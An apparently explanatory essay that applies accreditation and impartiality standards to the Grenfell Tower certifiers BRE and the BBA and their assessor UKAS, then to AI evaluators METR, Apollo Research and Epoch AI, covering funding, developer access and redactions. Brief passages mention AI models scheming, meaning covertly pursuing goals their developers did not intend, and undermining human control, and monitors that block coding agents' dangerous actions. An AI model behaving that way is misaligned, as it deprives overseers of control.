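Laboratories also take part in proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their answers. UKAS's assessors look at the results. These tests are good at exposing poor technique, but assessors can learn little about impartiality from them, because usually no client wants the sample to pass. NATA notes that proficiency testing isn't usual for most types of inspection.

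UKAS's assessors tell each body at the closing meeting that they have examined only a sample and may have missed nonconformities. They also depend on what the body chooses to tell them, and the inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London concluded that UKAS had relied too much on trust.

### Who pays the accreditation body

The accreditation body has a conflict of interest of its own, because the bodies it assesses pay it. UKAS collects an application fee before starting work, and it charges for assessments and continuing accreditation. If it withdraws an accreditation, it loses that customer's future fees, although it keeps the annual fee for the current year after a suspension or withdrawal, which reduces the short-term loss. Findings can also bring in money, because assessors quote for the time they will need to review the corrections. UKAS can therefore gain or lose money by being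 strict, but losing a customer would normally cost it more than a few hours of review would earn.

Clause 4.4 of ISO/IEC 17011 covers the accreditation body's own impartiality, according to the International Accreditation Service's course handbook *Understanding ISO/IEC 17011:2017* (2024). Clause 4.4.5, quoted in UKAS's *PAF Terms of Reference* (2024), requires a process for involving interested parties, with balanced representation and no single party predominating. An accreditation body must therefore consult outsiders about its impartiality, as certification bodies must but accredited laboratories need not. The ban on consultancy and the requirement that someone other than the assessor make the accreditation decision also limit what an assessor can do for a paying customer.

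EU law also imposes these duties. DAkkS's *Independence, objectivity and impartiality* explains that Regulation 765/2008 requires an accreditation body to be independent of the bodies it assesses and of commercial pressures. Because the accreditation body can't do without fees from the bodies it assesses, its independence has to come from how it organises its work.

It also matters whether a laboratory can change accreditation bodies. The British government has appointed UKAS as the country's only national accreditation body, so a British laboratory can't easily respond to a harsh finding by switching to another British one. The United States has several accreditation bodies, so a laboratory there can choose one, much as a tank maker chooses its certification body. Peer evaluation is meant to stop accreditation bodies from competing on leniency. But peer evaluators also work from a sample,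 and they can see the laboratory's softened result only if the accreditation body's own assessors could have seen it.

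## Grenfell Tower: what accreditation missed at BRE and the BBA

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. It was the UK's worst residential fire since the Second World War, according to Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024). The flames spread quickly mainly because the cladding panels had cores of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. Arconic had sold the panels with the help of a certificate, and Celotex had sold most of the foam insulation behind them on the basis of a fire test.

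The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which UKAS had accredited since the early 2000s, issued the certificate. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), which UKAS had accredited for large-scale fire tests since 2002, ran the test. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) reports the public inquiry's findings on all three bodies. The Inquiry concluded that the manufacturers had been dishonest, but also said that their dishonesty had worked "in a large measure" because the certifiers lacked competence and independence (quoted in Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell*).

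### BRE and the boards behind the red panels

Under government guidance at the time, builders could use combustible insulation on a building over 18 metres tall only if the complete wall met set criteria in a large-scale fire test, BS 8414. A pass applied only to the exact combination of materials tested. The insulation makers wanted a result that would help them sell their products for tall buildings in general.

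Celotex's first wall failed on 14 February 2014, when flames went over the top of the rig after 26 minutes. Philip Clark, who ran BRE's test hall, wore a head camera that recorded him saying it wasn't bad for a first attempt. He then turned the camera off. Jonathan Roper of Celotex told the Inquiry that Clark had suggested strengthening the outer panels so they wouldn't crack. Clark denied this, but the Inquiry believed Roper.

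For the second test, in May, Celotex used thicker panels. It also put fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards over the insulation at the top of the rig and around the temperature sensors that would decide the result. Thinner red panels covered the boards, and this time the wall passed.

BRE left the boards out of its description of the wall. Celotex asked Clark to remove a photograph that showed them. BRE kept it, but neither of the two colleagues who reviewed the report asked about the white layer in the photograph. Clark said he hadn't known about the boards. The Inquiry concluded that he had, partly because he had signed for the panels that covered them and had talked during the test about "changing two things at the same time".

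BRE held that the client decides what to test. That is reasonable to the extent that a laboratory needn't judge whether a design is typical of real buildings. But a laboratory does have to describe what it burned, and BRE had no reliable way to check that description. Its staff didn't routinely compare the rig with the drawings, and BRE hadn't trained them to read architectural drawings.

BRE also helped Kingspan, whose K15 product made up about 5% of the tower's insulation. In 2004, Sarah Colwell of BRE advised Kingspan on how to meet the test criteria. After a wall containing K15 failed badly in December 2007, BRE staff told Kingspan privately that the insulation had kept burning after the test flame went out, but agreed to say in writing only that the whole system had failed. During a test in March 2014, Clark was recorded advising Kingspan on how to argue about the results. BRE's witnesses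 denied much of this, but the Inquiry generally preferred Kingspan's internal records and the account of the employee who had written many of them.

Even so, BRE sometimes refused to give manufacturers the results they wanted. It refused to extend Kingspan's one successful test, from 2005, to other kinds of cladding. When Kingspan disputed the failure of the March 2014 wall and said it was consulting lawyers, BRE stood by its decision. An assessor who checked only whether BRE was willing to fail a client could have been reassured.

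The Inquiry found no evidence that Clark stood to gain personally. BRE had given him no training on impartiality, and no manager had discussed with him what advice he could give. For many years BRE was also the only UK laboratory that could run the test, so Celotex couldn't easily have threatened to go to a more lenient one. Over-familiarity may therefore explain Clark's behaviour better than fear of losing a client. The Inquiry put more weight on money, and concluded that BRE had sacrificed rigour and independence for financial sustainability. Both explanations could be right, since managers who want to please clients have little reason to pay for impartiality training.

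### The BBA's certificates for Reynobond and K15

Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE panels could be riveted flat to a frame or folded into trays, called cassettes, and hung on rails. Grenfell Tower had cassettes. In December 2004, a French laboratory ran fire tests on both forms for Arconic. The riveted panels reached class B on the European scale, but the laboratory stopped the cassette test early because the panels gave off so much heat. Arconic's contract with the BBA required it to hand over its test data, but Arconic sent only the riveted result.

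In January 2008, the BBA issued a certificate that covered both the riveted and cassette forms without distinguishing between them. Arconic had hidden the cassette test, but the BBA could still have noticed the gap, because the French laboratory's report limited class B to riveted panels. The certificate also stated that the panels "may be regarded as" having a Class 0 surface, a British rating based on small-scale tests, but the BBA had the British test results only for a fire-retardant version. Arconic's technical manager had proposed wording for several drafts, and the BBA accepted it each time.

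John Albon, a senior BBA manager, told the Inquiry that the client decided what the BBA would assess. He also said that a careful reader of the whole certificate would have seen that the BBA had no Class 0 tests for the polyethylene version. He accepted that the wording was "poor", and the Inquiry called it misleading. A certificate is of little use to designers if they have to work out from the small print that the front page is unreliable.

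The BBA had a second chance to find the error, because it reviewed certificates every three years. In a review that began in October 2013, it wrote to Arconic at least 12 times for information and got no substantial answer. It closed the review in January 2015 using only public material such as Arconic's website and brochures. Arconic had known since 2011 that its cassettes were only class E, and in April 2014, while the review was still open, it sent the certificate to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower. The BBA didn't at that time suspend certificates when clients failed to reply. If it had suspended this one after six months without a substantial answer, Arconic couldn't have offered it to the contractor as valid.

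When the BBA issued its October 2008 certificate for Kingspan's K15, it had no fire-test data on the version then on sale. It repeated a Class 0 claim from Kingspan's marketing brochure and cited a large-scale test that Kingspan had run on an older formula. Kingspan hadn't told the BBA that the formula had changed, or that four test walls with the new one had failed. In the certificate, the BBA also told designers of buildings over 18 metres to ask Kingspan for advice, which in effect handed part of its job back to the client, and Kingspan almost always told them that K15 was suitable.

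Two months later, the BBA proposed clearer wording. A Kingspan manager told his colleagues to "Let the file gather dust", and the new wording probably didn't appear until July 2013. That version introduced an error, which the BBA removed in December 2013 along with the advice to ask Kingspan.

Moore-Bick and colleagues traced these failures to a conflict between the BBA's need to attract customers and its duty to check their claims. They thought its other certificates probably had similar problems. That is a lot to infer from two certificates that investigators examined because of a disaster, and the failures may also have had more ordinary causes. The BBA had a backlog of reviews, and nobody there was an expert on how materials react to fire. The employee who took over Arconic's review had joined in September 2014 with no experience of cladding. But a backlog doesn't explain why the BBA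 let Kingspan delay a safety correction for more than four years.

### Rules that the two bodies broke

BRE was accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, and the 2005 edition, since replaced, applied to the Celotex tests. The BBA was accredited to ISO/IEC 17065, but ISO published that standard only in 2012, and certification bodies had until 2015 to adopt it. The 2008 certificates therefore fell under its predecessor, ISO/IEC Guide 65, which had similar requirements for evaluating products and using competent staff. The table uses the ISO/IEC 17065 clause numbers for the BBA.

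| Failure | Clause that should have caught it | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| BRE's staff advised clients on how to pass | ISO/IEC 17025:2005, 4.1.5: avoid activities that would reduce confidence in the laboratory's impartiality | BRE, and partly the rule |
| BRE left the boards out of its report | 5.10: describe and identify the item tested | BRE |
| BRE was slow to carry out and act on its own audits | 4.11 and 4.14: audit the work, find the causes of problems and correct them | BRE, then UKAS |
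| The BBA certified claims that it had no test data for | ISO/IEC 17065:2012, 7.4: evaluate the product against the requirements | The BBA, then UKAS |
| The BBA had no expert on fire behaviour | 6.1: use competent people | The BBA, then UKAS |
| The BBA renewed Arconic's certificate without the information it had asked for | 7.9 and 7.11: keep products under surveillance and decide what to do about breaches | The BBA, and partly the rule |

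Most of these rules were clear enough, and the bodies broke them. The rule on advice was weaker. ISO/IEC 17025 does not ban consultancy as the standard for certification bodies does, and the 2005 edition even included a note that customers value "advice and guidance in technical matters". Clark could have read that note and thought he was providing good service. The 2005 edition also did not require laboratories to look for risks to impartiality, as the current one does. A laboratory analysing those risks now should list conversations between test staff and clients, but the standard would still allow it to conclude that a short training course was enough.

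The rule on breaches lets the certification body decide how to respond. That discretion makes sense for a late form, but it also let the BBA decide not to suspend a certificate after more than a year of silence. An impartiality committee wouldn't normally read individual certificates, but it could have questioned that practice.

### What UKAS's assessors saw

UKAS rarely assessed the cladding work that mattered most at the BBA and BRE. Its policy was to assess each of the BBA's 13 product categories at least once every four years, but from 2008 to 2016 it assessed walls and cladding only once, in 2009. It planned to watch a BS 8414 test at BRE every year from 2011 to 2016 but watched only one, in 2016, and has no record of watching any from 2008 to 2011. ISO/IEC 17011:2004, the standard for accreditation bodies at the time, required them to regularly assess representative samples of the work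 they accredited. That rule and UKAS's policy were both adequate, and the fault here was UKAS's failure to follow them.

More visits probably wouldn't have exposed the magnesium oxide boards, because BRE almost always knew when assessors were coming, and an assessor who watched one test every four years was unlikely to see the Celotex test. But an assessor at any BS 8414 test could have asked who compared the rig with the drawings, and learned that nobody did so reliably. When UKAS finally watched a test in 2016, it found that BRE had no formal written procedure for running such tests. An assessor could also have found the boards by choosing the Celotex report from the files. Separate photographs in the report show the red panels and the white layer behind them, but the list of components mentions neither.

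At the BBA, the assessors mainly checked whether staff had followed the steps in each client's contract. Arconic's contract described those steps only in short headings such as "behaviour under fire". An assessor could confirm that the BBA had considered fire without finding out what evidence it had used. Lorraine Turner, UKAS's accreditation director, accepted that UKAS hadn't paid enough attention to this part of the BBA's work.

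UKAS did notice that BRE's internal audits were poor. In 2012, it warned that it wouldn't renew BRE's accreditation without proof of improvement, which BRE provided at the next visit. In 2014 and 2015, assessors again recorded delays in the audits, and in 2015 they also found that BRE hadn't investigated the extent of some of its faulty work. UKAS accepted a correction each time but never made BRE find out why the problem kept returning.

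UKAS also relied on bodies to report their own serious mistakes. The BBA learned in 2014 that its K15 certificate had contained a very serious misstatement about fire, but it neither told UKAS nor logged the error where an assessor would find it. Some trust is unavoidable when assessors see only a sample. The Inquiry criticised UKAS for not being more sceptical, and UKAS's visits after the fire support that criticism, because by then it had strong reason to be suspicious.

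UKAS visited the BBA in July and August 2017 to examine the Reynobond certificate. A correspondent had alleged that the certificate was out of date and that the BBA lacked competence. In July, the assessors required only two corrections, one about using the panels on tall buildings and one about the manufacturer's name, and the BBA had already found both errors. They reported that suitable test data supported the certificate, but missed that the data covered only riveted panels. The file also contained changes Arconic had proposed to the wording. The Inquiry thought UKAS should at least have asked whether these had affected the BBA's independence, although they don't prove bias, since a client may be correcting a mistake.

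The lead assessor on both visits, Cary Randall, had worked on certification at the BBA until 2012. His appointment complied with UKAS policy, which required a gap of two years, because five had passed. But the visits covered the BBA's work since 2008, including years when he was employed there. The Inquiry called the choice unwise, although he hadn't worked on the Reynobond certificate and had colleagues with him who had no ties to the BBA. The rule was partly at fault, because it was based on the time since an assessor had left the organisation, when it mattered more here whether he would be judging work from his own time there.

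UKAS had a similar problem with BRE four years after the fire. In October 2020, Kingspan withdrew several test reports because the material tested hadn't been representative of what it sold. UKAS learned of this only in March 2021, when an employee saw an article in the construction press. Its assessor John Leadbeater visited BRE in May. He found no evidence that BRE had run the tests incorrectly, but he found weak records and audits, and recommended that UKAS consider suspending BRE's accreditation if he saw the same problems again.

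BRE objected to his report, as it was entitled to do, and some of its objections may have been fair. But UKAS replaced the report with a milder one without consulting him, although he was the one who had seen the evidence. UKAS then withdrew that version too and left all criticism to the next routine assessment, where Leadbeater made numerous adverse findings.

### Reforms since the fire

UKAS told the Inquiry that its dealings with the BBA and BRE showed a need for improvement, and that it had changed several policies and procedures. It amended its contracts to make clear that accredited bodies must share information relevant to their accreditation, and that confidentiality doesn't bind UKAS in cases of fraud or danger to people's health or safety. After the report came out, UKAS said it had applied the lessons of the fire to its assessments and would work with the government on the recommendations.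 In that statement, it didn't respond to the individual criticisms.

Even with better assessments, UKAS would have limited powers. It can suspend or withdraw accreditation, but it can't fine a body or order it to correct a certificate. Accreditation is also voluntary, so a certification body can operate without it if its customers don't require it. The Inquiry called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory".

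The Inquiry recommended a new construction regulator that would assess construction products and issue certificates itself, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* (2024) interpreted this as replacing third-party certification with certification by the state. The Inquiry also wanted manufacturers to give the regulator a product's full testing history. That would have included Arconic's failed cassette test, but Arconic had already ignored a contractual duty to disclose it, so a legal duty would work better only if someone enforced it.

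In its February 2025 response, the government agreed to create a single regulator but declined to let it test or certify products, saying this would give the regulator a conflict of interest. It also began consulting on changes to construction products law, including oversight of testing and certification bodies. State certification would remove the need to win customers, which the Inquiry saw as the root of the BBA's failures. But if a regulator had certified Arconic's panels, it would have had to investigate its own certificate after the fire.

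## METR: an evaluator funded by donations that depends on developers for access

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates AI models without charging the companies that build them. It can't lose a fee by criticising a developer, so it avoids the pressure that the Grenfell inquiry saw as a cause of the BBA's failures. But it needs developers' permission to examine unreleased models and internal records, and any of them can refuse.

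METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. In November 2026 it published two reports on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

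### Testing, inspection or certification

In one of the two reports, METR estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than it used to. METR compared how quickly the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This part resembles testing, because anyone with the same scores and procedure should also get 1.9.

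The procedure is less settled than breaking a strip of steel. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory develop its own method if it validates the method, but METR had no reference value to check its method against because nobody knows the true rate of improvement.

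The report's main conclusion, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, is a judgement. Most of the team reached it by weighing the scores with interviews and internal records, and they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. This is closer to inspection, with Anthropic's research process as the item inspected, although the report doesn't assess that process against any requirement.

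The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is an inspection in the full sense because it judges Anthropic's models against a stated threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

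Such judgements can depend on small differences in wording. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Using figures from the private version of the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A technician could do that calculation, but deciding whether Anthropic had described the speedup fairly required judgement.

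Neither report is a certification, because "plausible" is much weaker than a statement that the models meet set requirements. AI evaluation also lacks much of what a certification scheme would need. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. She also says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

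If METR published only scores, it could seek accreditation as a laboratory and would not need an independence class. When it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, the inspection standard fits better, and METR has to be classed as either Type A or Type non-A. It could hold both accreditations for different parts of its work. An evaluator could try to avoid questions about its independence by calling all its work testing, but most readers care most about the judgement.

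### Donors, free tokens and partners

METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, has never accepted money from AI companies, and refuses gifts made by frontier company employees or at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as well as Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), by contrast, argues that evaluators should receive fair payment for their work.

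Donations remove the risk of losing a paying client, but a donor can have interests too. The rule on METR's funding page covers employees of frontier companies and doesn't mention investors in them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations, for a similar gap that lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR contributed to AEF-1, according to its *Careers* page.

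Developers do give METR what it calls significant free tokens, the units of text by which companies bill for the use of their models. METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for an evaluation seem harmless, since nobody expects an elevator inspector to pay to ride the elevator she is inspecting. Free tokens for general research and engineering are an inducement, even if nobody intends them as one, much as free maintenance of the inspector's own office elevator would be.

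METR could remove much of this inducement by paying the list price for its everyday use, which it can probably afford after raising $71 million. Access to unreleased models and internal records is the most valuable thing a developer gives METR, but Anthropic doesn't sell it and METR can't get it elsewhere.

METR also depends heavily on one developer for this access. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But its updates page lists ten evaluations, reviews and similar exercises each involving a single developer between October 2025 and early November 2026, and seven of them concerned Anthropic and three OpenAI. Unlike the toy laboratory, which got 45% of its income from Client A, METR gets no income from Anthropic, but it relies on Anthropic for much of its material.

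METR has a conflict of interest policy and separate principles for working with AI companies. It commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't meet the requirement in clause 4.1.4 of the 2026 inspection standard to reduce the threat to impartiality itself.

### Annex A.1 applied to METR

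No accreditation body appears to have given an AI evaluator an independence class, so the table below analyses only the wording of Annex A.1. It treats the November work as the inspection. Anthropic would be the client, because the 2026 edition defines a client as whoever requests the inspection, regardless of who pays. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reported that Anthropic invited METR.

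The literal reading applies the words as written, while under the purposive reading the test is whether a tie could give METR a reason to favour one result.

| Clause | Question | Literal reading | Purposive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1a | Is METR independent of the parties? | Doubtful. The parties include Anthropic, purchasers of its models and regulators, and METR has a contract with the European AI Office | Probably, unless a finding affects the Office's own decisions |
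| A.1b | What is the item? | Anthropic's models as of 15 July, or all frontier models if the accreditation certificate is that broad | The model or process that the report judges |
| A.1b | Does METR use the item? | Not the unreleased models, which METR didn't ask to try | No |
| A.1b | Does it use "similar competitive items"? | Yes, it uses several developers' models in its own work | Ordinary use is harmless, but free supply is a risk to manage |
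| A.1b | Does it help design the item? | Not the models, but possibly the safety policy | Only if METR judges work that it helped to shape |
| A.1c | Does its legal entity do any of these things? | Yes, it uses AI models | No |
| A.1d, items 1 to 3 | Does it share owners, board appointees or managers with a developer? | Probably not, but an assessor would check the board | Same |
| A.1d, item 4 | Can a developer influence the outcome by other means? | Yes, through its control of access | It depends on what the developer can do with that control |

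METR fails the literal reading mainly because its staff use AI models. Almost every evaluator would fail for the same reason, since few people who study these models work without them. The literal reading does let an assessor check compliance in minutes, and it covers a real risk to impartiality, because staff who rely on Claude every day have a practical reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

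But clause 6.2.9 of the 2026 edition allows inspection bodies to use artificial intelligence if it is suitable for the task. If the ban were applied literally, an elevator inspector could use Claude to sort her photographs and remain Type A, but an AI evaluator who used it to sort test results could not. NATA's comparison of the two editions neither repeats the 2012 note on items a body needs for its own operations nor lists it as withdrawn, so an evaluator can't be sure the note still applies.

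The literal reading would also make the label nearly useless, because METR and a developer's own evaluation team would both be Type non-A. Readers couldn't tell from the label that one of them belonged to the company under assessment. The purposive reading is better on this point because ordinary use of a model gives METR little reason to favour any developer.

Using the client's product as a measuring tool is harder to defend. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the November assessment, and METR used most of them for data analysis. If those tokens were for Claude, METR used the client's model to analyse evidence about the client. This resembles testing with a customer's equipment, which ACCREDIA does not accept. An evaluator could reduce the problem by repeating the important calculations with another developer's model or with ordinary software.

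Whether METR helps to design the item depends on what counts as the item. METR doesn't build frontier models, but it prototyped the idea of tying a developer's safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies based on that idea. When METR judges whether a model has crossed a threshold in such a policy, it is working within a framework it helped invent. This is a much weaker connection than designing the threshold itself, but METR might still find it hard to conclude that thresholds of this kind don't work.

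The access agreement raises the hardest question under either reading. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. The power to decline requests can't by itself count as influence, since any building owner can also keep an elevator inspector out of the machine room, and the inspector then reports that she couldn't see the motor.

Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed this and drew no conclusion about it, so the change didn't make any published result less valid. Clause 7.1.4 requires that changes requested by a client not affect a body's impartiality or the validity of its results, and METR could probably show that it complied. But Anthropic still decided that one question would go unanswered, so it influenced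 the outcome of the inspection if "outcome" includes which questions are answered.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement seems to have made them operationally dependent on Anthropic.

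On the purposive reading, METR could plausibly be Type A when it evaluates a model already on sale, because it could buy the access it needs. Type non-A seems safer when its staff work inside a developer on terms the developer can narrow. The standard allows METR's classification to differ between these two kinds of evaluation.

### A risk analysis for METR

METR would need an impartiality risk analysis whatever its type. The table uses ILAC's four-column format. "Now" marks practices that METR has described publicly, and the rest are suggestions.

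| Situation | Impartiality risk | Control measure and its monitoring | Where to embed the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer can end METR's access | Staff soften findings so that the developer invites them back | Now: METR controls its methods and conclusions. Add: a minimum period of access that a bad report can't shorten, and a published count of refused requests | Access agreement, report template |
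| Developers supply free tokens | Staff favour a generous supplier | Now: METR discloses the tokens. Add: METR pays for use outside evaluations and publishes the value of the rest | Purchasing rules, annual accounts |
| An evaluator discusses a job with the developer | She avoids annoying a future employer | Now: METR disclosed one case, and a colleague reviewed the work. Add: she leaves the project when talks begin | Employment contract, project roster |
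| Evaluators have friends at the developer | They trust a friend's account too easily | Now: METR discloses such ties in general terms. Add: staff declare close ties and don't work on those companies | Staff declarations, project roster |
| The developer can redact evidence | Readers can't check whether the conclusion is fair | Now: METR reports redactions that matter. Add: an outside reviewer sees all the evidence | Access agreement |

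METR risks losing access when it criticizes a developer, but at least one harsh review didn't end the relationship. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. Five months later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

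However, this is a single case, and Anthropic had just publicly promised stronger outside assessment, so excluding a critic would have looked bad. Readers of published criticism also can't see what staff decided to leave out. In its November assessment, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR might also lose donations if it lost access, because donors have committed money for risk assessments that are much harder to do from outside. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the promise of future access at all. A minimum period of access would help, but the developer would still decide whether to renew it.

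A developer can also influence an evaluator by offering its staff jobs. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, which should make it easier to keep staff, though a developer can offer shares as well. During the November work, METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

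The review could have caught a weak argument in the draft, but not a difficult question that the team member never asked in an interview. Moving someone off the project as soon as job talks begin would be safer, but it would be a considerable loss to such a small team, particularly if that person knew the subject best.

METR also disclosed in an earlier report that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from evaluating those companies, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict. Such ties are a good reason to keep the staff who have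 them off evaluations of that developer, but METR could still assign colleagues who have no close ties to it.

Social ties could also bias an evaluator in the other direction, making it too quick to find danger. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI catastrophe. Evaluators may share that worry. Removing people with friends at Anthropic would not correct this bias, so METR would also need reviewers who are sceptical of catastrophic risk.

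One of METR's security measures could help with impartiality. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers involved know which developer it came from. The codenames are meant to prevent leaks, but they could also let a colleague review a score without knowing which developer's model received it. Such a blind review wouldn't work for an eleven-week assessment of a named company.

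Under the same confidentiality policy, staff are to base comments about developers on public information and avoid blanket statements outside official communications. These rules protect secrets, but they also mean that nearly all of METR's criticism has to appear in its published reports, so its publication terms matter a great deal.

### The November 2026 redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November reports. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The material it couldn't describe included estimates of algorithmic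 progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a report on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research could speed it up further by explaining how to do it. But the right to redact would also have let Anthropic remove evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell whether it did.

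The inspection standard wouldn't have prevented any of this. Under clause 4.2.1, an inspection body must keep what it learns confidential unless the client has published it or agreed to its release. This works well when an elevator owner commissions an inspection, because the owner receives the full report. METR's readers are the public, who see only what the client hasn't removed. METR had the right to announce the redactions, which was better than the standard's default. Under that default, it would have needed Anthropic's agreement to publish anything it had learned in confidence.

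METR's publication terms have also improved. It did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to publish its findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said it had more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind. But according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could approve what non-public evidence METR published.

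The redactions have become harder to accept. In October 2025, METR (2025) found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic risk report justified on balance. In a later review, METR (2026) judged such decisions on four criteria: their scope, the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material was important. In November it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. A rule that METR always publish a verdict on all four criteria would help, because METR would find it harder to say less when it feared losing access.

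It isn't clear which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. But its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and the same finding strengthens the case for restrictions. An assessor at the toy laboratory knows that Client A wants its toys to pass, but an assessor at METR wouldn't know whether to look for an estimate that was too high or too low, and would have to compare the reasoning with the evidence.

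Someone outside METR could make that comparison confidentially. A reader who doubts a toy-testing laboratory's result can buy the same toy and have another laboratory test it. But nobody can repeat the November assessment without Anthropic's records. A second evaluator or an accreditation assessor would therefore need to see the unredacted evidence, and Anthropic would have to agree to that too.

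## Apollo Research and Epoch AI: evaluators paid by developers

Apollo Research evaluates models from many of the same developers as METR, but asks them to pay. It specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, relies mainly on donors but also works for developers. In 2024 it published a mathematics benchmark without disclosing that OpenAI had commissioned it.

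All three standards allow clients to pay for the work, so neither Apollo Research nor Epoch AI would fail an assessment just for charging developers. An assessor would look at what the payment depends on and what else the evaluator does for the same client.

### Apollo's case for fees

Apollo Research set out its policy on 26 November 2025. It wants AI evaluation to develop like larger, established industries. Until a better arrangement exists, it generally asks whoever it works for to pay a fair market price.

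Donations hadn't given Apollo Research much financial security. In a December update, it said it was still looking for philanthropic funders to commit to recurring seven-figure donations, and that its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

Under its conflict of interest policy, Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome of its work and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays off that company's evaluation. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

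Apollo's refusal of outcome-dependent pay covers its contract with the developer, but clause 4.1.7 of the 2026 inspection standard concerns how a body pays its own staff. An assessor would therefore also want to see Apollo's bonus rules. A researcher who earned a commission whenever OpenAI renewed its contract would have a reason to please OpenAI, even if the contract paid Apollo the same whatever the result.

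The rule on grants and investments is stricter than anything in the three standards, which would let a laboratory accept a client's grant and manage it as a risk. But the published rules don't mention selling other products or services to a developer, and Apollo has since moved further into that business.

### Apollo's other business

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, which had housed it as a nonprofit, to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its legal form. Apollo argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and began building a separate product arm, though philanthropy still pays for some of its research and governance work.

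Apollo's main product is Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents and blocks dangerous actions, such as deleting a company's code. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, it works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and has a free version and a version for large organisations.

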